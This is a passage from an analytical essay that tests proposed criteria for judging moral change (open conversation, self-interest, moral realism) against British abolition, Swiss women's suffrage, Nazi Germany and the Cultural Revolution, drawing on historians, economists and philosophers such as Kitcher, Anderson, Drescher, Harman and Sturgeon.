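The requirement of equality and sympathy also rules out slavery and Nazism almost before anyone speaks, since a man can't treat someone as an equal in conversation while regarding her as his property. Kitcher's version therefore gets these cases right partly by assuming something that slaveholders and Nazis denied.

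### Testimony and sugar

The planters could easily answer back. The Jamaica Gleaner (2015) reports that dozens of members of both Houses of Parliament owned slaves in the Caribbean, and that they persistently blocked emancipation. The campaigners took 46 years, from 1787 to 1833, to overcome their opposition. For part of that time the abolitionists themselves found it hard to speak, when a conservative backlash against the French Revolution temporarily halted their movement (HistPhil, 2023).

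Some of the people affected also took part. Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano, who had both been enslaved, published books in 1787 and 1789 and belonged to the Sons of Africa, a group of Black abolitionists in London. Tam writes that their work helped refute the claim that Africans were naturally fit for slavery. Cugoano demanded the end of slavery itself when most campaigners wanted to end only the slave trade. Many white campaigners offered enslaved people pity and protection, and Anderson credits Black abolitionists with correcting them by arguing that enslaved people were owed rights.

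People in Britain who couldn't vote could join the campaign against slavery by giving up sugar. Gleadle and Hanley's *Children Against Slavery* traces the first big boycott to a pamphlet that William Fox published in 1791. Contemporaries clearly didn't know how many people took part. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson claimed that 300,000 families had joined by the end of that year, which the historian Seymour Drescher considers a reasonable guess, but the writer Maria Edgeworth put the figure at 25,000 people in 1792. Women's anti-slavery societies led a larger boycott in the 1820s. One of its main texts was Elizabeth Heyrick's 1824 pamphlet, which called for immediate abolition.

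Going without sugar is better evidence of conviction than signing a petition, because it takes daily effort. It was also a small experiment in living for the families who did it. Some children joined in, including a ten-year-old in Paisley who refused sugar after reading Fox's pamphlet. Planters were still free to publish pamphlets of their own.

Tam has a serious objection to calling this a democratic process. Nearly all the founders, petitioners and boycotters were white Britons, and the enslaved people on the plantations could not take part directly, let alone equally. She also thinks that most of the British public already knew slavery was wrong, and that the campaign succeeded by making the slave trade a matter of national honour.

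A test that requires everyone affected to take part equally would wrongly flag British abolition as corruption, because most of the people who stood to gain from it had no say. Their exclusion is no reason to suspect the change. It is more worrying when the people a change will hurt can't object, so the test works better if it concentrates on them. Abolition passes that version, because the planters, who were going to lose their human property, objected for decades.

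### The experiment with free labour

Drescher (2004) explains in *The Mighty Experiment* that when Parliament freed the enslaved, many people regarded it as a huge social experiment. According to Marques (2003), in a review of that book titled *Seymour Drescher, The Mighty Experiment*, they meant to judge it mainly by whether free workers could grow more sugar, more cheaply, than slaves in Cuba, Brazil and the United States.

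Earlier trials had not gone well. Haiti had almost stopped exporting sugar since its revolution, and a settlement of free Black people in Sierra Leone had failed commercially. Abolitionists explained these results away. Edward Stanley, the minister who introduced the emancipation bill, said that Haiti "had proved nothing at all".

The British experiment began reasonably well. During the apprenticeship years, the violence people had feared did not occur, and sugar production fell only a little. After full freedom in 1838, freed people left the plantations wherever they could find land, and the cost of labour rose. The Westminster Review's *British Philanthropy and Jamaica Distress* (1853) reports that sugar imports from Jamaica fell by about 40 per cent between 1838 and 1851, although imports from Britain's other sugar colonies rose. Marques concludes that the opponents of abolition had generally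 made better predictions than the abolitionists, except about its morality.

Many white observers concluded from the empty cane fields that freed people were lazy. Anderson thinks they missed the obvious fact that freed people were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. Freed people wanted to be their own masters, which white people admired in one another. Griffith-Hughes (2003), in *A Mighty Experiment*, largely blames the Jamaican planters, who drove their workers away by trying to coerce them.

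Later evidence supports the freed people's view of what they were doing. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2020) covers 14 British sugar islands from 1838 to 1913. Where it became easier for smallholders to avoid the plantations, fewer people went to prison and farm wages rose. UCLA Anderson Review reports that wages rose 38 per cent more in Grenada, where plantation crops had shrunk to about a quarter of exports, than in Barbados, where plantations still dominated.

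So the experiment in Jamaica did badly if the aim was to produce sugar, and much better if the aim was for people to run their own lives. Somebody has to choose between these aims. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that everyone affected should help to design such experiments and interpret the results. She finds that freed people who contested the terms of their work won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them. But a planter could have asked why a field worker's opinion of the experiment should count as much as his own, and the tester can't answer without taking a side in the original dispute.

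The results could still settle some questions for both sides. A planter who had predicted a massacre could see that there wasn't one.

### Swiss men vote twice

Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by two to one in 1959 and accepted it by about the same margin in 1971. In both campaigns, opponents were free to argue their case in newspapers and at meetings, and they could vote, which the women could not.

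Swiss women could not vote on their own inclusion, so a strict rule about participation would count against the change. But such a rule would be useless as a test, because it would count against every extension of the vote to a new group, a decision that has to be made by people who can already vote. Women did take part in other ways. A petition for the vote collected nearly 250,000 signatures in 1929, and about 5,000 people, mostly women, protested outside the parliament in Bern in March 1969. In Kellogg's account, Kitcher regards the exclusion of suffragists from the conversation as an error that people could have corrected.

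The 1959 vote raises a different problem. The debate was about as open then as it was twelve years later, but it led to the opposite result. If an open debate were enough to make a result trustworthy, men would have been entitled to trust the refusal too.

Experiments in living help to distinguish the two national votes. On the day of the 1959 referendum, the men of Vaud voted to let women take part in cantonal politics. Neuchâtel followed later that year and Geneva in 1960. By the end of 1970 women could vote in nine cantons, including Zurich, so men elsewhere could see what had happened. In Geneva, the share of men voting no in the national referendums fell from about 40 per cent to 9 per cent, while in the country as a whole it only halved. Geneva was more favourable from the start and might have moved faster anyway. Still, its steeper fall is what one would expect if men's fears faded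 once they had seen women vote.

Some women also didn't want the vote. Kitcher's method starts from complaints, so he worries about cases where people accept the limits placed on them so completely that nobody complains. He proposes that societies regularly review such limits even when everyone seems content. This is sensible, but it can be abused. The women who campaigned against suffrage in Massachusetts and Switzerland gave reasons, and a reviewer who discounts those reasons as the product of a bad upbringing treats the women much as China's thought reformers treated their students.

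### Germany before and after 1933

Until early 1933, Germans could oppose Nazism in public, and many did. An association of Jewish veterans handed out leaflets pointing out that 12,000 Jewish soldiers had died for Germany in the First World War. Stormtroopers attacked opponents and broke up meetings, but they had not silenced the opposition. Millions came to support Hitler anyway, and the test fails to detect the corruption of their values, as it did when applied to them one at a time.

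The question is more useful for the country as a whole, because the Nazis silenced their opponents without first persuading most voters. Two-thirds of voters had chosen other parties in November 1932, and the Nazi vote was falling. On 28 February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, an emergency decree suspended freedom of the press and of assembly. On 23 March, with stormtroopers in the chamber, the Social Democrat leader Otto Wels spoke against the law that let Hitler's government legislate without parliament. All 94 Social Democrats present voted no. By mid-July the Nazi party was the only legal party.

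The values that spread through Germany after that clearly fail the test, which agrees with the modern verdict. An observer could have applied the test at the time, since the government published the decree and journalists reported the arrests. The new order couldn't count as a fair experiment in living, because a German in 1938 could see that unemployment had gone, but the people the regime had ruined couldn't tell him what it had done to them.

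### Wall posters in Beijing

The Cultural Revolution is a harder case, because it began with a surge of public argument. On 25 May 1966 Nie Yuanzi, a party official in the philosophy department of Peking University, and six colleagues put up a poster accusing the university's leaders of holding back the movement. Many people on campus answered with posters attacking theirs, and for a week it was unclear which side would win.

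Posters soon appeared all over China. Anyone with paper and ink could accuse an official by name, and crowds gathered to read and argue. In August the Party's Central Committee issued sixteen points to guide the movement, telling people to settle debates by reasoning and to protect the minority, "because sometimes the truth is with the minority". Factory workers and students were disrupting the lives of powerful officials and forcing them to explain themselves, and some of their grievances were real. On the surface, this looks a lot like the contention Anderson recommends.

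The Cultural Revolution convinced some intelligent people. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson, for example, visited China in 1967 and published a sympathetic book about the movement two years later.

But Mao, the most powerful man in the country, was exempt from criticism. Posters attacked officials in his name, and rival factions each claimed to be more loyal to him. The officials had more power than the students, but the students had Mao's support, and he decided who won. The argument at Peking University ended on 1 June 1966, when he had Nie's poster broadcast to the nation, and the head of the university lost his post within days.

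The accused couldn't answer back either. Accused teachers and officials usually faced a struggle meeting, where they stood with bowed heads while a crowd shouted accusations and took any defence as proof of a bad attitude. Bian Zhongyun had no chance to argue with the girls who killed her. In the debates about class that summer, speakers often had to state their family background first, and the crowd might shout down someone from a "black" family, one of the people the movement was going to hurt most.

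An observer in June 1966 could have missed some of this, but already had reason to be suspicious. In 1957 Mao had invited people to criticise the party, which then punished more than half a million of them as "rightists". Anyone who remembered this would have known that an invitation to speak did not guarantee safety. By the end of August 1966 an observer in Beijing had much clearer evidence, because Red Guards were killing people in their homes and the police had orders not to interfere with the students.

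At least one person, a student of German in Beijing named Wang Rongfen, did see it. The speeches at the first great Red Guard rally reminded her of Hitler's. In September 1966 she wrote to Mao that the Cultural Revolution was not a mass movement, because one man with a gun was manipulating the people. She then took poison, survived, and spent more than twelve years in custody.

It was not always obvious whether opponents could answer back. In January 1967 a small Beijing newspaper printed an essay by Yu Luoke, a young man from a "black" family, who argued that no one should suffer for their parents' class. Thousands of people read it, and an observer that month might reasonably have decided that the debate was open. But the authorities arrested Yu a year later and executed him in March 1970.

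It is therefore better to ask what happens to people who criticise the movement's own leaders than just whether people are criticising someone powerful. The radical journalist William Cobbett abused William Wilberforce in print for years, and the abolitionists could only write back. A tester can make this comparison without deciding who was right about slavery or communism. But she may have to wait for somebody to criticise the leaders, and where everyone is already too frightened to do so, she may mistake silence for agreement.

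### Revolt, law and force

Abolition involved debate, but its opponents gave way because they were forced to, not because they were persuaded. The rebellion in Jamaica in the winter of 1831 made slavery look dangerous as well as wrong. About 200 enslaved people died in the fighting, according to the Jamaica Gleaner, and the authorities executed 300 more. Marques reports Drescher's view that Parliament finally acted because of fears for the colonies' safety, under pressure from a huge petition campaign. Parliament then overruled the planters by law, and for decades the navy stopped slave ships by force. Kellogg quotes a commentator on Kitcher's lectures who calls much of moral progress "a history of power" rather than of conversation.

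Anderson can reply that revolt was a way of answering back. Enslaved people on Jamaican plantations had no vote and no newspaper, and their owners controlled the courts. By rebelling, they told people in London that the planters were wrong to call them content. Tam points out that enslaved people had always rebelled, so revolt can't by itself explain why Britain changed when it did. That is a fair point about causes, but it doesn't make the revolts less informative.

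But a Red Guard could also have defended his violence as the only language that officials understood. The cases differ in what the force prevented people from doing. The Act of 1833 stopped planters from owning people but left them free to argue for slavery, and they went on publishing their complaints and running the colonial assemblies. The Nazis and the Red Guards used force against people for what they said, or to keep whole groups from being heard. This distinction fits most of the evidence, but it still counts against the Allies in Germany, who decided which newspapers could appear.

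It also shows how incomplete the British change was. History Today cites historian Hilary Beckles's finding that colonial forces killed more Black people while suppressing Caribbean revolts in the 50 years after 1838 than in the 50 years before. After emancipation, planters could answer back much more safely than the people they had owned.

Kitcher replies differently. He agrees that past progress was often violent, and thinks it was slower than necessary because people did not use a better method. In his view, abolition is justified because an ideal conversation would have supported it. That may well be true, but it makes what people actually did in 1831 or 1833 irrelevant to the test's result. A Maoist could say just as confidently that an ideal conversation would have supported him, and the tester would have no record to check.

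## Does it help to ask who gained from the change?

A self-interest test treats a change of values as suspect if it favours the people who adopt the new values. It relies on finding out who ended up richer or more powerful, which a tester can often do, whereas nobody can observe an ideal conversation between a planter and the people he owned.

Gain is a reason for suspicion because people drift towards beliefs that suit them, usually without noticing. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same papers from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement, one as the injured rider and the other as the driver. When the students knew their roles before reading the papers, 28 per cent of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent when they learned their roles afterwards.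 Reading for a few minutes with a side to defend seems to have changed what they thought was fair. A planter had a side to defend all his life, with much more money at stake.

Gaining from a belief doesn't make it false. A tenant who thinks landlords should give notice before evicting anyone has a stake in the question and may well be right. So "suspect" is a weaker label than "corrupt", but the two have to count as the same in scoring, because otherwise the test could never be wrong.

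### Did Britain give up slavery because it no longer paid?

The historian Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, thought it helped to ask who gained from the abolition of slavery. According to a summary in the New York Review of Books, his *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) argues that profits from slavery helped to pay for Britain's Industrial Revolution, but that the West Indian colonies declined after American independence. The soil was worn out, the planters were in debt, and they survived by selling too much sugar to a protected British market. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition," he wrote, and he said the same of emancipation in 1833. He admired the abolitionists' propaganda but didn't think it was decisive. If he was right, Britain recognised that slavery was wrong when it no longer needed it, so a test that asks who gained should flag the change.

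Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that Parliament had acted against Britain's economic interests while slavery was near the height of its potential. Trade with the British West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. It peaked at about a fifth of Britain's overseas trade between 1803 and 1807, and its long decline began only after Parliament had cut off the supply of captives. The historian David Eltis later strengthened this case. Between 1807 and 1834 the enslaved population fell by about 11 per cent in Jamaica and 25 per cent in the newer sugar colonies, because more people died than were born and the planters could no longer buy new captives. On this account, much of the decline that Eric Williams used to explain abolition was a result of it.

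Drescher's book left open why many people at the time believed that the West Indies were failing. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books suggests that they may have been thinking of older islands such as Barbados, where conditions were worse than in the rich new colonies. If politicians acted on that belief, they may have thought they were giving up very little. Still, the reviewer concludes that Drescher undercut a vital part of the theory.

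Historians still disagree about how far economics explains abolition. In Walvin and Radburn's *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’*, James Walvin says that the economic explanation has become the general consensus in this century, but he thinks it overlooks a much wider revulsion against cruelty. Nicholas Radburn gives more weight to religion, but adds that by 1787 trade with India was overtaking Caribbean slavery, so ending slavery did not put the empire at risk.

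### The price of abolition

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They also estimate that about 5,000 Britons died, most of them from disease. They call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

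People who quote this figure often take it for the navy's bill. The historian Alan Lester corrects campaigners who have used it that way in arguing for a memorial to the West Africa Squadron, which hunted slave ships. Naval patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 percentage points of the total, and compensation to slave-owners for 0.09. Most of the rest is business that Britain gave up, including 0.55 points for the slave trade and its supplies and 0.54 for exports to the West Indies. Dearer sugar cost consumers another 0.24. (The listed items add up to 1.95 points, and match the printed total of 1.78 only without the lost exports to West Africa, so "nearly 2 per cent" is as precise as the figure deserves.)

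Lost profits matter as much as money spent in a test of self-interest, since someone who turns down money is also acting against his interests. But lost profits are harder to measure, because they depend on how much trade Britain would have done if it had kept its slaves.

Many Britons knew that ending the slave trade and slavery would cost them money. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose sales to Africa. In 1833 officials expected compensation for slave owners to require a 4 per cent rise in taxes for ten years. From 1835 to 1846 the protection of free-grown British sugar cost consumers more than £5 million a year, and Parliament debated this openly. Asking who gained rightly raises no suspicion about people like the cutlers.

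It is less clear why they paid. Kaufmann and Pape find that most committed abolitionists cared less about a worldwide human community than about the sins of their own country. Most of the movement's energy came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the official Church, which owned two plantations in Barbados, as parts of one corrupt system that also oppressed them at home. Many of them believed that God punished nations as well as individuals. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen asked why England was suffering war and the threat of revolution, and told his readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the reason.

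Someone who frees slaves so that God will spare England is, in a sense, protecting himself. A tester who counts that as self-interest has to flag some of the most devoted abolitionists, along with anyone else who does right partly for fear of hell. They pass if she counts only worldly gains, which is more sensible because a test that treats every motive as selfish can't distinguish between people.

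Politicians had more worldly reasons. Only about thirty members of the House of Commons were reliable abolitionists before 1807, so they needed allies. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the ruling Tories could look responsive by conceding abolition, which threatened them less than parliamentary reform. After 1832 Dissenters made up about a fifth of the electorate, and governments needed their votes. Lester takes their article to show that British anti-slavery was mostly self-interested humanitarianism, which goes further than Kaufmann and Pape do. They say that politicians gained from the alliance, but also that the activists who pushed for abolition bore their share of the costs.

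Some slave-owners gained too. Ablan (2024) finds that revolts made owning slaves less profitable, so giving them up for compensation became more attractive. Members of Parliament were more likely to support abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had rebelled. This effect accounts for around forty votes. Under the test, these votes would reasonably count as suspect, but an owner who took the money may never have changed his mind about slavery.

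The naval campaign is better evidence of conviction because Britain sustained it for so long. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study of the campaign by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. At its peak around 1850, more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol. The patrols caught about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, but they reduced the trade only modestly until Brazil, the largest remaining market, passed a law against it in 1850, partly under British pressure. Some members of Parliament tried to end the patrols because they cost so much. Gwee and Tan examined the votes and found that principled opposition to the slave trade explained support for the patrols better than anything else.

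Radburn points out that anti-slavery later served the empire well. Britain attacked and annexed African states whose rulers refused to sign treaties against the trade. But according to Kaufmann and Pape, Britain's West African bases had almost no use for decades except in suppressing the trade, and nobody in 1807 could have foreseen the scramble for Africa in the 1880s. A tester should therefore ask what people could expect to gain when they changed their minds, rather than what later generations gained.

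### Manufacturers with little to lose

People can also follow their interests by taking up a cause that requires no sacrifice from them. Figueroa and Fouka looked for this in about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade, matched to 9,134 English parishes. Parishes that industrialised faster sent more petitions. Prosperous towns might differ from other places in many ways, so they also predicted industrial growth from underground coal and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills, and found the same pattern.

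Among the members of Parliament who could vote on emancipation in 1833, those with industrial interests were 36 percentage points more likely than others to have voted with the anti-slavery side at least once. The gap was still 27 points after allowing for party, religion, education and constituency. Slave-owners were about 21 points less likely to have voted that way at least once. About 30 per cent of the merchant members and 15 per cent of the gentry had links to slave-ownership, but only one manufacturer did.

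Manufacturers, then, had little to lose. The researchers found no sign that manufacturers stood to gain directly, because neither support for free trade nor a stake in textiles explained their votes. Ideas also mattered. Aristocrats had fewer links to slavery than merchants did, but if anything they supported abolition less. In speeches on slavery and other subjects, manufacturers used more words about fairness and harm and fewer about loyalty and authority.

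The historian David Brion Davis suggested that factory owners could gain indirectly from attacking slavery, because it made wage labor look free and fair by comparison, however harsh it was. The potter Josiah Wedgwood, a famous abolitionist, ran his own works like an autocrat. If this counts as a gain, the test wrongly flags many manufacturers' opposition to slavery. But for the gain to motivate them, they would have had to foresee a subtle effect on public opinion. It also doesn't explain why the Sheffield cutlers or the families who gave up sugar opposed slavery.

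People's interests seem to explain resistance to abolition better than support for it. The manufacturers had little to lose, which may have made it easier for them to see that slavery was wrong, just as the students in the lawsuit experiment judged more alike when they read the papers before taking a side. If so, having little to lose is a reason to trust someone's new values a bit more, although holding those values then proves little about the person's courage.

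### Slavery becomes a "positive good"

In the American South, opinion moved the other way. Many slaveholders of the founding generation called slavery an evil they could not safely end. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good". Teaching American History says he led southern opinion far from the older view. The number of enslaved people in the United States had grown from almost 700,000 in 1790 to about two million in 1830.

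The test correctly flags this change. The Bill of Rights Institute's *John C. Calhoun, “Slavery as a Positive Good,” 1837* connects the new defence to the spread of profitable cotton farming into the Deep South. Calhoun himself says in the speech, excerpted in *Senator John C. Calhoun Sees Slavery as a "Positive Good"*, that he must speak freely because "the honor and interests of those I represent are involved".

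Money was probably not the only cause. Abolitionists were attacking southern slaveholders in stronger terms, and in 1831 Nat Turner had led a revolt in Virginia that terrified white people. Slavery had also already been profitable when its owners were still apologising for it. But profit does seem to have shaped opinion. Masera and Rosenberg, cited by Figueroa and Fouka, find that pro-slavery politics weakened in parts of the South that lost their advantage in growing cotton. Insults and fear alone wouldn't obviously explain why southerners' views followed the cotton trade.

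Most white families in the South owned no slaves, yet many of them came to share Calhoun's view. Some hoped to buy slaves one day, and others sold food or services to planters. Even the poorest of those who did neither had a higher social standing than any Black person. A tester would catch this last group's change of view only by counting status, as well as money, as a gain.

### Women who wanted the vote

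A woman in Boston who came to believe in votes for women stood to gain the vote herself, so the test flags her belief as possibly corrupt. This is a serious mistake, because the same test would discount an enslaved man's belief that nobody should own him. Anyone whom an unjust rule harms will gain when it ends, so the test casts most doubt on the people who know most about the harm.

Women who came to oppose their own right to vote may also have had something to gain, even though they were turning down a form of power. The sociologist Susan Marshall argues in *Splintered Sisterhood* (1997) that leading opponents of suffrage were wealthy women who already had influence through their families and charities, and would have lost some of it to poorer women who could vote. If she is right, the test flags women on both sides and can't show which of them had the better values.

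A Swiss man who voted for women's suffrage was voting to roughly halve the weight of his own vote, which seems to make men easier to judge, but men could also gain from women's rights in less obvious ways. In *Women's Liberation: What's in It for Men?* (2009), the economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt ask why men in nineteenth-century England and America gave married women rights over property and children long before women could vote. In their model, a man wants to keep power over his own wife but doesn't want his daughters' husbands to have the same power over them. He also wants his grandchildren to do well, and because the model assumes that mothers care more than fathers about their children's welfare, he wants his sons' wives to have more say in how the family spends its money.

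In the model, when education brings little reward, a man's wish to control his wife outweighs his reasons for wanting women to have rights. As education becomes more valuable, he loses more by leaving other men's wives powerless, and at some point he prefers a law that gives rights to all women, including his own wife. The model fits the rough timing of the reforms, but it concerns property and family law and doesn't explain why men later shared the vote. It also stretches the idea of self-interest to include a father's wish to keep his daughter safe from a bad husband, even though a father who wants this is close to seeing why the law was unjust. If that wish makes his change of mind suspect, hardly any reform that leaves people better off will pass the test.

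Politicians had plainer interests in women's suffrage. In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), the political scientist Dawn Teele argues that they supported it when they were competing hard for office, expected women's votes to help them and faced a strong women's movement. In France, the lower house voted for women's suffrage in 1919, but the Senate blocked it, and women got the vote only in 1944. Many senators from the anti-clerical Radical party feared that Catholic women would vote for the right. In Britain, many Liberals hesitated because giving the vote only to propertied women might have helped the Conservatives.

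Asking who gained is more useful for explaining the timing of laws than for explaining anyone's values. A French Radical may have voted against women's suffrage even though he believed women deserved the vote, and a rival may have voted for it only to keep his seat. The test can flag both votes, but we can't tell from them whether either man changed his mind about women.

### What Nazis gained and gave up

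Many Germans gained from Nazism. A law of April 1933 removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, and other people took their jobs. Non-Jewish doctors and lawyers lost competitors, and businessmen bought Jewish firms for much less than they were worth. The historian Frank Bajohr estimates that at least 100,000 people in and around Hamburg bought goods taken from Jews at public auctions between 1941 and 1945. Some of these buyers had no interest in racial theory and just wanted cheap goods. If a buyer also came to believe that the former owners had deserved to lose their property, the test rightly flags his change of view.

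Asking who gained works much worse for the Nazi Party's early members. A man who joined in 1928, when the party was still on the fringe, paid dues, gave up his evenings and risked a beating. From June 1930 Prussia, the largest German state, forbade its civil servants to belong to the party, so membership could end their careers. By the party's own count, political violence killed 84 of its members in 1932. Many of the men who wrote their life stories for Theodore Abel were proud of such sacrifices.

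After Hitler took power, the regime gave early Nazi Party members preference for public jobs. Someone applying the test in 1934 might flag a man who joined in 1928 because of this reward, though he could hardly have expected it when he joined. If the tester counts only gains he could have expected then, as she had to with the abolitionists and their empire, he passes, and the test misses one of the most dangerous kinds of convert.

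The Nazis would have welcomed this kind of test. The party's 1920 programme put the common good before the individual's, and its speakers accused Jews and bankers of caring only about money. A young stormtrooper who had lost his job for the cause could feel, with some justification, that he had proved his sincerity. But people can make sacrifices for terrible aims, and those sacrifices may make it harder for them to admit that the aims were wrong.

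### What the Red Guards stood to win

Red Guards had interests as well. University places were scarce before 1966, and admission depended on marks, political record and family class. The children of officials had the right background but not always the best marks, while children of educated families often had good marks but the wrong background. A movement that attacked teachers and examinations could help officials' children. The slogan that a reactionary's son must be a scoundrel also flattered them by treating their birth as a kind of merit. In a study of Guangzhou schools published in 1980, Anita Chan, Stanley Rosen and Jonathan Unger found that officials' children mostly joined factions that defended the existing order, and that students from educated families were more likely to join the rebels.

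Andrew Walder's *Fractured Rebellion* (2009), by contrast, shows that students in Beijing's universities ended up on opposite sides despite having similar backgrounds and prospects. In June 1966 the party sent teams of officials to run the campuses. Students had to decide quickly whether to obey them, without knowing what Mao wanted. Some who defied the teams were denounced as enemies. When Mao withdrew the teams that summer, these students wanted to clear their names, and those who had cooperated now had reason to fear them.

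By 1967 the rebels had split into two camps that did not clearly differ in class or doctrine. They kept fighting largely because losing was dangerous. The winners could brand the losers as counter-revolutionaries and ruin their lives. These students had strong interests, but many of those interests were created by the movement after the students joined. They explain why people found it hard to stop, but don't explain well why people became zealous.

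Other Red Guards gave up a good deal. Small groups of Beijing students volunteered to live as herders or farmers before Mao ordered anyone to go. A cemetery in Chongqing holds several hundred people, including students, who died for one of the city's factions in 1967 and 1968. Some must have been defending themselves or looking for glory, so their deaths don't show that they were unselfish. But a student who expected to die for Chairman Mao was not acting to get a university place, so the test gives no reason to suspect her values.

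### Counting only power over others

A narrower rule might avoid these false alarms. An enslaved man who wants to be free would gain control of his own life, whereas Calhoun's constituents wanted to go on controlling other people's lives, so a tester could flag a change only if the new values would give the people who adopt them more power over others. She would also have to check whether that power is mutual, because a vote gives everybody a little power over everybody else, but a woman with a vote has no more power over her neighbour than he has over her.

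The narrower rule clears suffragists, enslaved people and nearly all the petitioners. It still flags the defence of slavery, including the views of white southerners who owned nobody but expected Black people to obey them. Kaufmann and Pape write that many abolitionists wanted to turn freed people into pious and docile workers, and describe their programme as closer to cultural imperialism than to respect for equals. The rule can also flag that ambition as suspect without flagging the belief that nobody may own another person.

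Early Nazis also fail this test if the tester counts the power their values entitled them to, as well as what they had already gained. The party's 1920 programme already denied that Jews could be citizens. A stormtrooper who was poor, bruised and out of work in 1930 had gained nothing, but he had come to believe that people like him should rule over his Jewish neighbours. The Red Guards fail for a similar reason, because they believed they were entitled to search, humiliate and beat anyone they called an enemy.

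The refined rule therefore agrees with the modern verdict on the main changes in the four cases, but it does so by testing what the new values would permit instead of who gained. The original question of who gained was one that accountants and historians could investigate. A tester who already thinks domination is wrong could use the refined rule to condemn whatever she dislikes and present the result as a finding about self-interest.

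This charge applies only partly to the rule, because people can agree about who would have power over whom without agreeing on whether it is right. Thomas Jefferson, who owned hundreds of people, wrote that slavery made masters tyrants and that their children learned to be tyrants by watching them. A slaveholder could therefore accept that power over others is bad for a person's judgement, which would give him a reason to distrust his belief that slavery is right, even if he still holds it.

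But many good changes also give some people power over others. A police officer who comes to believe that the police should arrest men who beat their wives wants the police to have more power, so the rule flags her. It also flags the Allied officials who decided what German children would read. And it flags the members of Parliament who decided in 1833 that they could overrule the colonial assemblies, because they were claiming power over planters, who had no equal power over them.

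The rule also misses people who corrupt themselves by submitting. Hu Ping's classmate learned to distrust his own mind, which gave him no power over anyone and gave Mao a little power over him. The rule would also miss a woman who is persuaded that her husband should cast the household's only vote. The tester could also suspect any change that gives anyone, including its promoters, more power over others, but then she would have to flag every child who learns to obey a teacher.

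The tester could make exceptions for power that protects the people under it, or that those people would have good reason to accept. Calhoun would have claimed both exceptions for slavery, since he described the enslaved as better off than the poor of Europe and their masters as something like guardians. To reject his exception and keep the one for teachers, the tester needs to know whether the authority he claimed for masters was justified, and she cannot learn that by counting who gained what.

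## Does it help to ask whether the change moved towards moral truth?

A tester who rejects the authority that Calhoun claimed for slaveholders has to say that he was wrong about what one person may do to another. A moral realist can say so directly, because realists hold that slavery was wrong whatever Calhoun thought of it, and that people who came to see this learned a moral truth.

A realist test could mean three things in practice. The tester could compare the new values with her own moral beliefs. She could ask whether a moral fact, such as the injustice of slavery, helped to cause the change. Or she could ask whether the change went in the direction human values are heading in the long run.

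### Comparing the new values with our own

A tester who shares the modern verdict will get all four cases right by asking whether the change moved towards moral truth, but only because she judges moral truth by her own views. A Nazi school inspector in 1938 could have used the same test to confirm his own views in every case.

An essay in The Philosopher lists objections to the claim that we now know slavery was always wrong. One is that thoughtful people in the ancient world had much the same emotions as we do and had their own justifications for accepting slavery. Another is that moral opinions have changed in ways nobody foresaw, so some of today's will probably change too. These objections suggest that a tester should be less sure of her answers on questions people still dispute, where she would most need a test, though they give nobody a good reason to think slavery might be all right.

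A person can also reach a true belief through a bad process. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, imagine someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that he believes it only because of a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief may still be true (one species does grow wild there), but he no longer has a good reason to hold it. Suppose a similar pill had made a planter hate slavery. A tester who only compares values would pass him, although he learned nothing and a different pill could have made him a Nazi. The tester also needs to know whether the truth played any part in changing his values.

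### Can injustice cause anything?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman doubted that moral facts explain anything. In his best-known example, you see some youths set fire to a cat and think at once that it is wrong. Your upbringing and psychology explain why you think so, and Harman saw no need to add that the act really is wrong. He contrasted this with the case of a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone by. The best explanation of what she sees includes a real proton.

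Nicholas Sturgeon answered him in "Moral Explanations". MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sturgeon, "Moral Explanations"* (2009) describes his test of whether a fact matters to an explanation, which is to imagine that the fact were not so and see whether the result would have been the same. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would have had to lack the racism and paranoia that made him so, and then he would not have ordered the murder of the Jews. If slavery had been less bad, enslaved people would have suffered less, and the movement against slavery would probably have grown more slowly.

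Harman could reply that this changes too much, and that we should keep Hitler's personality and the suffering of enslaved people as they were and take away only the wrongness. Sturgeon accepted that people might then have made the same moral judgements, but pointed out that physics has the same problem. If the physicist's theories were badly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still think she had seen a proton. So he thought Harman had found no problem specific to ethics.

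Sturgeon's argument about slavery also includes a historical claim. According to Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), he thought slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America, and that this explains why strong opposition first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and English- and French-speaking North America. This is doubtful, because many later historians have rejected the idea that Latin American slavery was mild, which owes much to a 1946 book by Frank Tannenbaum. On the sugar estates of Brazil and Cuba, enslaved people died faster than children were born, while the enslaved population of the United States grew. Yet Brazil kept slavery until 1888, longer than any other country in the Americas.

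Joshua Cohen made a more careful case in a 1997 essay, "The Arc of the Moral Universe". Michael Blake summarises the argument in his review of the book that includes the essay, *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays* (2011). Slavery was unjust because it went against enslaved people's interests in their well-being, autonomy and dignity. For the same reason, enslaved people resisted, which made slavery expensive to maintain, and other people came to oppose it on moral grounds. So the facts that made slavery unjust also made it hard to sustain. Cohen meant that the injustice itself had effects, beyond those of people's belief that slavery was unjust.

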